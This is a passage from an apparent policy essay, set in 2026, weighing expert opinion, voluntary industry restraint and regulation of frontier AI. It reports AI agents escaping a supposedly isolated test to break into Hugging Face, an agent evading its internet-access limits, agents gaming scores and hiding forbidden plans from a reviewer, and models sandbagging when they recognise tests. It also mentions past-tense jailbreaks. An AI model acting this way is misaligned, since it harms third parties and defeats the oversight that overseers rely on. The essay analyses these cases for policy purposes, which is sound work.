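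These numbers are less reliable than they look, because they are guesses about something that has never happened and can change a lot with the wording of the question. The researchers' median date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain for two events that sound so alike. The risk figure probably depends on wording too. An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes, but it had different participants and its figure didn't include loss of power. A legislator can reasonably conclude that many researchers take catastrophe seriously, but the 10% is too uncertain to base a cost-benefit calculation on.

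A third study did cover who should act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if everyone carried on as usual. "Catastrophe" included any loss above $100 billion, so a very bad cyberattack would count even if nobody died. The experts assigned the highest responsibility for addressing the risks to both the developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as governments and regulators.

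Surveys that ask researchers about slowing AI down are smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, and nearly four in ten wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of the 103, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development. This may well be the same survey, with those who wanted to stop included in the figure, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

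*Coordinated Pausing* cites an older survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This is a view about what companies ought to do, so an expert could hold it without wanting any law. The experts also didn't have to agree on what would be sufficiently dangerous.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

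The letter asks for less than its reputation suggests. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A government that did exactly what the letter asks would pay for technical work and open talks with other countries, but would not yet restrict anybody. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their endorsement shows how far opinion in the industry had moved, but it also means their staff took little risk by signing.

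The signatories want the government involved because they think no company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, defecting means racing ahead. Musk made much the same argument about companies to the governors in 2017, and the letter extends it to countries.

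The researcher Geoffrey Irving doesn't accept this as an excuse. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports him as saying that the companies could stop on their own if they wanted to, and that they avoid responsibility by presenting the race as purely a coordination problem. He is right that nobody forces them to build the next model, and some have paused briefly. But one company's restraint would do limited good if its rivals carried on, so his point is more relevant to judging the companies than to deciding whether a law is necessary.

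### Amodei's change of mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) goes further than the letter and gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI (recursive self-improvement), which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the result. The other is the Hugging Face attack. He grants that it hurt nobody and cost little, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

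He says a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have learned very little from the extra months. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models now misbehave in ways that matter, so he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger. That depends on the companies spending the time on safety.

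At first his remedy was mostly voluntary. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards with help from their governments, and the United States would then seek an agreement that included China. On 30 November he asked for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

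- Developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- A government agency, or an outside body that it authorises, would test and audit models, and officials could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
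- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Officials could also halt a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety standard for that level.

The power to halt training or release makes this heavy regulation, although Amodei rejects a moratorium. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already called for compulsory testing in June. In the sequel, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He would let states pass stricter laws than Congress, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused. His position therefore doesn't support the view that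 the government should leave AI to specialists.

Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but doubts that it would work. He argues that a risk report is useful when a company writes it honestly, but he can't see how a law would define one that a reluctant company couldn't game. He also questions Amodei's claim that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great and because he believes careful developers can build it safely. The first reason would disappear if China paused too, and Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would then support a pause. He also complains that Amodei asserts the third reason without arguing for it. The complaint is fair, because the rest of the essay assumes that slowing down will be enough.

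In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI, published a paper with Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic and others. It called on politicians to oversee models capable of recursive self-improvement, according to Yeni Akit. The joint authorship matters because Pachocki and Clark help run competing companies, and neither company would obviously gain from exaggerating the other's danger.

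The Trump administration has rejected slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a serious objection to an American moratorium, but a much weaker one to compulsory testing, which need not cause the US to lose a large lead.

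### MIRI gives up on research alone

Some specialists think even Amodei's law would be far too weak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the two small centres that dominated the field in 2015, spent most of its history on the mathematics of making very capable AI systems reliably pursue the goals their builders intended. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders had concluded that research on controlling superintelligence was extremely unlikely to succeed before somebody built it, and that the best remaining hope was an international agreement to halt its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made this case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

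They argue that AI differs from ordinary engineering. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a failure with an AI system much more capable than people might leave no chance to try again. Developers also train their models without fully understanding what the training produces, so good behaviour in tests may not last once a system is powerful enough to act without constraint. If both points hold, more research at the present pace can't make it safe to keep developing more capable AI.

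MIRI's change of course is striking evidence against trusting research alone, because it comes from people who had committed their careers to research. It is weaker evidence for a halt, because many researchers who have studied the same problem are less pessimistic, and MIRI formed its basic picture of the danger before today's language models existed. Mathematicians also have no special authority on the political question of whether the world's governments could agree on a halt and enforce it.

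MIRI is not alone. In 2025 more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories also included religious leaders and politicians, so the total is weak evidence of specialist opinion. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's sequel by promoting a bill for a permanent ban, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported.

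### The specialists who oppose heavy rules

The most developed argument on the other side is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They treat inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products as separate stages. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. If AI spreads in a similar way, society will have time to notice problems and fix them.

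Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual safety proposals put the defence in the wrong place. A model that drafts a polite email lacks the context to detect whether the sender plans to use it for fraud. The recipient's spam filter and bank are better placed to catch the fraud. Licences and other restrictions on who may build powerful models would become harder to enforce as the cost of building them falls. Such restrictions would also leave the world dependent on a few companies, so that a fault in one product could hurt everyone at once.

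They therefore prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes better defences for computer networks and other critical systems, and more technical expertise inside government. They also want policies that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, some of which would need binding law. In a September 2025 guide, they added that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable. They argue against licences and moratoriums, but their position leaves plenty of room for process rules.

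The events of 2026 are a problem for this view. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before the company had sold them to anyone, so slow adoption by customers protected nobody. AI companies, where recursive self-improvement would happen, also adopt their own tools very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the agents escaped because a company failed to contain them, which ordinary security practice can improve, and that the harm was small. Both replies are reasonable so far, but they would become less convincing if the escapes continued after the companies had tightened their security.

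Yann LeCun would regulate the uses of AI but not research and development. He has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text won't reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build limits into the more capable designs that eventually replace them. He also fears that rules on models would stop companies and universities from sharing them openly and would protect the largest firms from competition. In 2023 he accused Altman, Amodei and the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, of stirring up fear to get such rules.

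Gary Marcus, a psychologist, is about as sceptical of language models as LeCun, but he saw their unreliability as a reason to regulate. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Six months later, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he complained that no new laws had passed and that nobody had found a way to stop the models from making things up.

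LeCun's friend Bengio replies to him and other critics in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He concedes that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, but he thinks this favours starting early because laws, agencies and treaties take years to set up. He adds that companies can profit from risks whose harms fall on everyone else, as fossil fuel companies have done, so their engineers' good intentions are not enough.

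Some people who worked on AI safety opposed a pause on safety grounds. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, who led research on interpreting AI models at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would backfire. She said that safety researchers make progress by testing ideas on the newest models, and that without new ones they would have to rely on theory alone. She also expected chips to keep improving during a pause, so that developers would make a sudden leap when it ended, and expected work to move to countries with looser rules. She was writing in the time of GPT-4, when models offered much less to study. Amodei now agrees that capable models are the best material for safety research, but he concludes that researchers need more time with the ones they have. The waiting period that Anthropic is testing on itself allows for this, because staff can use a new model for safety work during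 that period if they have confirmed that internal use is safe. Belrose's worries about a sudden leap and about work moving abroad still apply to any slowdown that only some countries join.

### Who counts as a specialist?

The answer a government gets depends on which specialists it asks. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish in leading journals and conferences. Frontier companies publish less and less, so the sample probably has too few of the researchers closest to the newest systems. "Pacing the Frontier" has the opposite limitation, since only employees of those companies could sign it, and nobody knows how many read it and declined. A 10% response rate could cause a similar distortion if worried researchers were more likely to reply. The Delphi panel included policy advisers and governance specialists, who may be more likely than engineers to see a role for government.

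The most outspoken insiders are more alarmed than the wider field, but the gap is smaller than headlines imply. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) presented Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade as startling. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey also said 10%, but that question had no ten-year limit and included disasters less severe than extinction. So the insiders differ from their colleagues mainly in how soon they expect the worst and how bad they think it would be.

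Experts' views also differ by employer. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI. Company staff may trust their employers because they can see precautions that outsiders can't, or because people rarely think badly of those who pay them. The survey can't separate these explanations. Still, an employee who says her company is moving too fast deserves more credit from legislators than one who says everything is under control, because she is arguing against her own interest.

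Amodei's motives are harder to judge. He wants officials to have the power to block his own company's products, which looks costly for Anthropic. But he also writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic has taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. A rule that slows every developer equally suits whoever is ahead. The rule may still be a good one, since a company can profit from a sensible policy, but Amodei's support for it isn't disinterested.

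Even honest specialists know only part of what a legislator needs to know. An AI researcher can say whether current tests would reveal that a model was deceiving its developers, but people who study China are better placed to say whether it would respond to an American slowdown by slowing down itself. Amodei takes the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Former bank supervisors would know better than he does whether such officials keep their independence. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from outside their field, since their case depends heavily on the economic history of electricity.

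AI researchers aren't reliable forecasters of their own field. Bengio admits that before ChatGPT, most of them, himself included, thought its abilities were decades away. A law should therefore still make sense if their forecasts turn out to be wrong. Because they underestimated the technology, the error is no reason to assume that they exaggerate now.

### Deferring to specialists is not the same as leaving AI alone

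Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio want governments to step in, while LeCun opposes rules on the technology itself, so a legislator can't settle the matter by deferring to the most eminent specialists.

Specialists with opposite forecasts would accept some of the same measures. Amodei would make companies disclose serious incidents, while Narayanan and Kapoor want incident reporting so that policymakers can learn what goes wrong. Nearly all of the 51 experts in a survey that *Coordinated Pausing* cites thought laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities, though some may not have wanted the law to require it. People can support these process rules without believing that extinction is likely.

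But specialists disagree about whether officials should have the power to stop a model. Amodei would give them that power, and MIRI would go much further. LeCun would object to any such control over research, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions on models would make society more fragile. No large survey described above asked researchers to choose among these options, so claims that "the experts" support or oppose licensing go beyond the evidence.

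A legislator who wants no AI law at all would be overruling most specialists. Even LeCun wants rules for the uses of AI, and the head of one of the leading AI companies is asking Congress to give the government the power to stop his own company. The legislator could still be right, because most specialists could be wrong about the danger or naive about government.

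## Can research and voluntary restraint deal with the danger?

Legislators who pass no AI law are counting on researchers to learn how to control AI systems in time, and on companies to hold back until the researchers succeed. There are reasonable arguments for both hopes, and events in 2026 tested them.

### The case for leaving it to specialists

People inside the companies can see a dangerous fault before anyone else. In 2025 several developers tested new models and couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, so they released them with extra safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The developers were following safety policies they had written themselves, and they acted before anyone was hurt.

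A developer can also change how it trains or tests a model within days, while a major law typically takes years. For example, some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a finished model's answers by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold doesn't cover. A company can fix a gap like that in its own policy within a week.

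Voluntary promises can also show legislators which rules are practical. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people called such promises a good first step because they were quick and flexible and let policymakers see prototype policies in use.

Scientists have governed themselves before. The standard example is the February 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California. AI researchers followed that precedent when they met there in 2017.

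### Asilomar, 1975

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the tumour genes to people, and Berg put off that step. In 1973 other researchers found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

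The moratorium came first, in July 1974, when Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Berg's group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of America's biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

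About 140 people, mostly biologists with some lawyers and physicians, then met at Asilomar to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the containment to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed restricted laboratories with special equipment. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments seemed too dangerous to do with the methods of the time.

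In June 1976 the NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines for every institution that took its grants for such work, and an institution that broke them could lose its funding. The guidelines did not cover private companies, although many said they would follow them. This did not satisfy the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for some months and in 1977 made a version of the NIH rules binding on everyone in the city. Congress debated several national bills but passed none.

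Finally, the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only simple precautions. No known epidemic has come from this research.

### Where the comparison fails

Asilomar was a success for self-government by specialists, but it depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks. Above all, most of the scientists worked at universities and needed public grants, so once the NIH adopted the guidelines, researchers who ignored them risked their careers. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, who have no comparable reason to enforce a safety rule.

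Very little money depended on the experiments in 1975. Genentech, the first company built on the new technique, opened only the following year. A biologist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but nobody had invested billions of dollars in the result. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and that a company which delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Berg recommended the Asilomar approach to scientists in other fields in a 2008 article for *Nature*, but warned that it would be too late for this approach once company scientists dominated the research.

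Only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models, probably fewer than the number of laboratories that could splice DNA by 1975. But these companies are direct rivals and are spread across several countries, some of which are rivals themselves. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anybody can then modify the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Voluntary restraint would therefore depend on thousands of people who couldn't all be invited to a conference.

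The biologists also knew roughly what containment meant. They could weaken a bacterium and test whether it survived outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally reliable way to weaken a capable agent while keeping it useful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be contained.

Even in 1975, the scientists at Asilomar were under outside pressure. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable if somebody fell ill, and many of them expected the government to write rules if they didn't. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that specialists can design sensible limits quickly, but much weaker evidence that such limits hold without the backing of a public body.

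### How much safety research is there?

AI safety research is a small field, but it has grown quickly. One estimate from 2025 put the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical safety research and another 500 in related work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Such counts depend on which jobs are classed as safety work. Spending is harder to measure because companies rarely report it separately, and nobody appears to have a reliable total.

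Publications have grown faster than staff. A recent count found 2,328 safety papers accepted at major machine-learning conferences, and the yearly number rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026. The increase is so large partly because there were almost no such papers in 2019. Safety's share of all accepted papers also rose more than 25-fold, so the growth of the conferences explains only a small part of the increase.

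A count of papers doesn't measure whether the research works or is keeping up with the systems it studies. If AI systems can do some of the research, the number of human researchers might matter less.

### Can AI do the safety research?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in AI models. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, seeking power, and obeying a disguised harmful request (a jailbreak). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small AI model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

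A separate program scored every trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to succeed. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

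For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had no information about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. However, the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and it doesn't prove that AI now outperforms safety researchers.

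A smaller experiment came closer to what the companies would like to do. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only those ten faults.

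The researchers found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of those attempts became a reported result. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing program would approve it. Chen and colleagues concede that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not hold for more capable ones. Two of the three researchers also had positions at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they were testing Anthropic's models. But they published their code and benchmarks, so others can check the work.

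The main limit is that the agents needed a score they could try to raise. If a fault is new, rare or too subtle for anyone to have written a benchmark for it, they have no such score. Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues make a related objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Much safety research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a collection of evidence shows that a system is safe. Automated researchers could produce a convincing answer containing a serious mistake that neither people nor other agents notice. The company would then release the next model believing that it had solved the problem. The paper argues that this could happen even if no agent were trying to sabotage the work.

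The experiment, which cost very little, makes it more plausible that research will keep up with known faults. It is less reassuring about catastrophic risk, which depends heavily on faults that nobody has measured yet.

### Can anyone tell whether a model is safe?

Voluntary restraint also depends on good measurement, because a company won't hold back a dangerous model that it believes is safe. Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do afterwards, a problem they call the "evaluation gap".

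Many benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A model can sometimes find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut that wouldn't help it in real work. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm and sympathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were about the same as those of more reliable models, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

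Testers also can't think of everything. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. So a model may still have faults when testers find none, especially if they had little time or access.

The most worrying problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. In experiments, some have deliberately performed worse than they could. If a model does this in a test for dangerous abilities, the company may conclude that the model needs no special safeguards.

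Safeguards are improving. Bengio and colleagues report that harmful answers have become harder to get from a model, though users can sometimes still get them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Several layers of protection are more robust than one, because one layer may stop what another lets through. Developers still can't quantify how likely a model is to fail in a particular way, which engineers can do in some mature industries where safety is critical. Evidence on how well companies' safety practices work outside the laboratory is also limited.

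The report covers evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that the systems of that time weren't capable enough to escape human control permanently. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI contained its agents. But the agents escaped from a test, so another problem is that testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous.

### Did companies keep their promises of 2023?

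In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 specific actions and gives each of the 16 companies a point for every action it had publicly documented by the end of 2024.

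The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. Weights matter because a thief who copies them has the whole model without the developer's monitoring.

These scores may make the companies look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well without publishing how. Some of the companies that scored zero do little training of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. The largest developers did better. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60%.

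The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company gets the same point for something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the agreement, since the White House set up no way to monitor the companies and much of the wording was too vague to check. They recommend that future promises specify what counts as keeping them and require companies to report their progress publicly.

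### Promises to pause

Many companies later wrote more detailed safety policies, partly because 16 of them had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published or updated one. Their central idea is an "if-then" commitment: if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must apply certain safeguards before going further.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the best-known example. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and so drew partly on the graded containment of 1975. Each level set standards for security and release, and the company pledged to pause development if it couldn't meet them.

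Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work (Frontier Safety Roadmaps) and regular assessments of danger (Risk Reports).

A serious argument for the change is that a company which slows down alone will lose to its rivals, as Musk told the governors in 2017. But a pledge with this exception is weakest when it is most needed, because companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead. The old pledge at least gave outsiders something definite to hold Anthropic to.

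The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, concludes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 measures of responsible conduct. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The institute's summary shows no grade above D+ for "existential safety", meaning plans to keep control of much more capable systems.

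The grades call for some caution, because a different panel might well have given higher ones. The Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and several reviewers are well known for their worries about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to inspect and adapt. The evidence of weakened pledges doesn't depend on the grades, though, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

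As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, OpenAI's policy required the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until its safeguards met a matching standard. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some work on the model in August, announced on 1 September that it had reached the level, and began releasing it two days later, with the full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. The release may have been reasonable, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided when it had met it.

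### The pauses of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own agents, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. Chen and colleagues saw the same fault in a much less harmful form when their agents gamed a score.

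Like OpenAI, Anthropic had a problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly set up tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

Both companies then paused or delayed some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

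Despite the August measures, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

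### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It has four layers:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
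- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

This is better designed than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it requires someone outside the company to check its work and names the people who must hear the results. The ban on unintended hacking also responds directly to what happened that summer.

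But the accord created no legal duties. It doesn't set up a common auditor appointed by the government or specify how auditors should test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under its terms, the companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what the auditor finds, so the public could have as much trouble checking these promises as Wang and colleagues had with the earlier ones. The auditor also can't stop a release under any of the layers, so the board can release a model that the auditor thinks is unsafe.

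The signatories left open the possibility of a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The accord could become a model for a statute, as supporters of voluntary commitments hope, or a reason to delay one.

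### Do the pauses show that self-regulation works?

Defenders of self-regulation can read the pauses as a success. Two leading companies found serious faults, told the public about them and slowed down, although nobody could legally force them to. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch in a very competitive market. It also seems to have caught the September failure on its own, which suggests its monitoring had improved since July. A new agency might have needed months to reach the same decisions.

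A less favorable reading is that companies pause only after something has gone wrong. In July, the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The longest pauses followed incidents, in the same year that several companies weakened their promises to pause in advance. The companies also chose how long to pause and what to fix, and the August fixes didn't prevent another failure in September.

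The second reading fits most of the evidence better, but it is too simple. The clearest exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after internal tests, before any customer could use it. The safeguards of 2025 are another, although adding a safeguard costs a company far less than stopping work. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model in November by at least six weeks. That looks more like a planned delay than a reaction to an accident. Companies can evidently act early, but they haven't shown that they will do so at a high cost when there has been no recent scandal.

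It is also hard to tell how much of the companies' restraint is due to outside pressure. OpenAI shelved its model about five weeks before an election in which AI was an issue, while most of the public wanted companies to slow down and politicians were discussing new laws. The biologists of 1975 likewise expected the government to step in if they failed. If the threat of regulation helps make companies careful, Congress could weaken the voluntary restraint it was relying on by ruling out regulation.

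How much this matters depends on how bad the first serious failure is. Learning from accidents worked tolerably well in July because the attack did little lasting damage and OpenAI could contain its agents. It would not work for an irreversible failure. OpenAI said in September that it would resume the paused training only when confident it had additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe the tests as unreliable, so that confidence could be mistaken, and the accord gives no outsider the power to overrule the company.

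## Who pays for safety research and advocacy, and does the money bias them?

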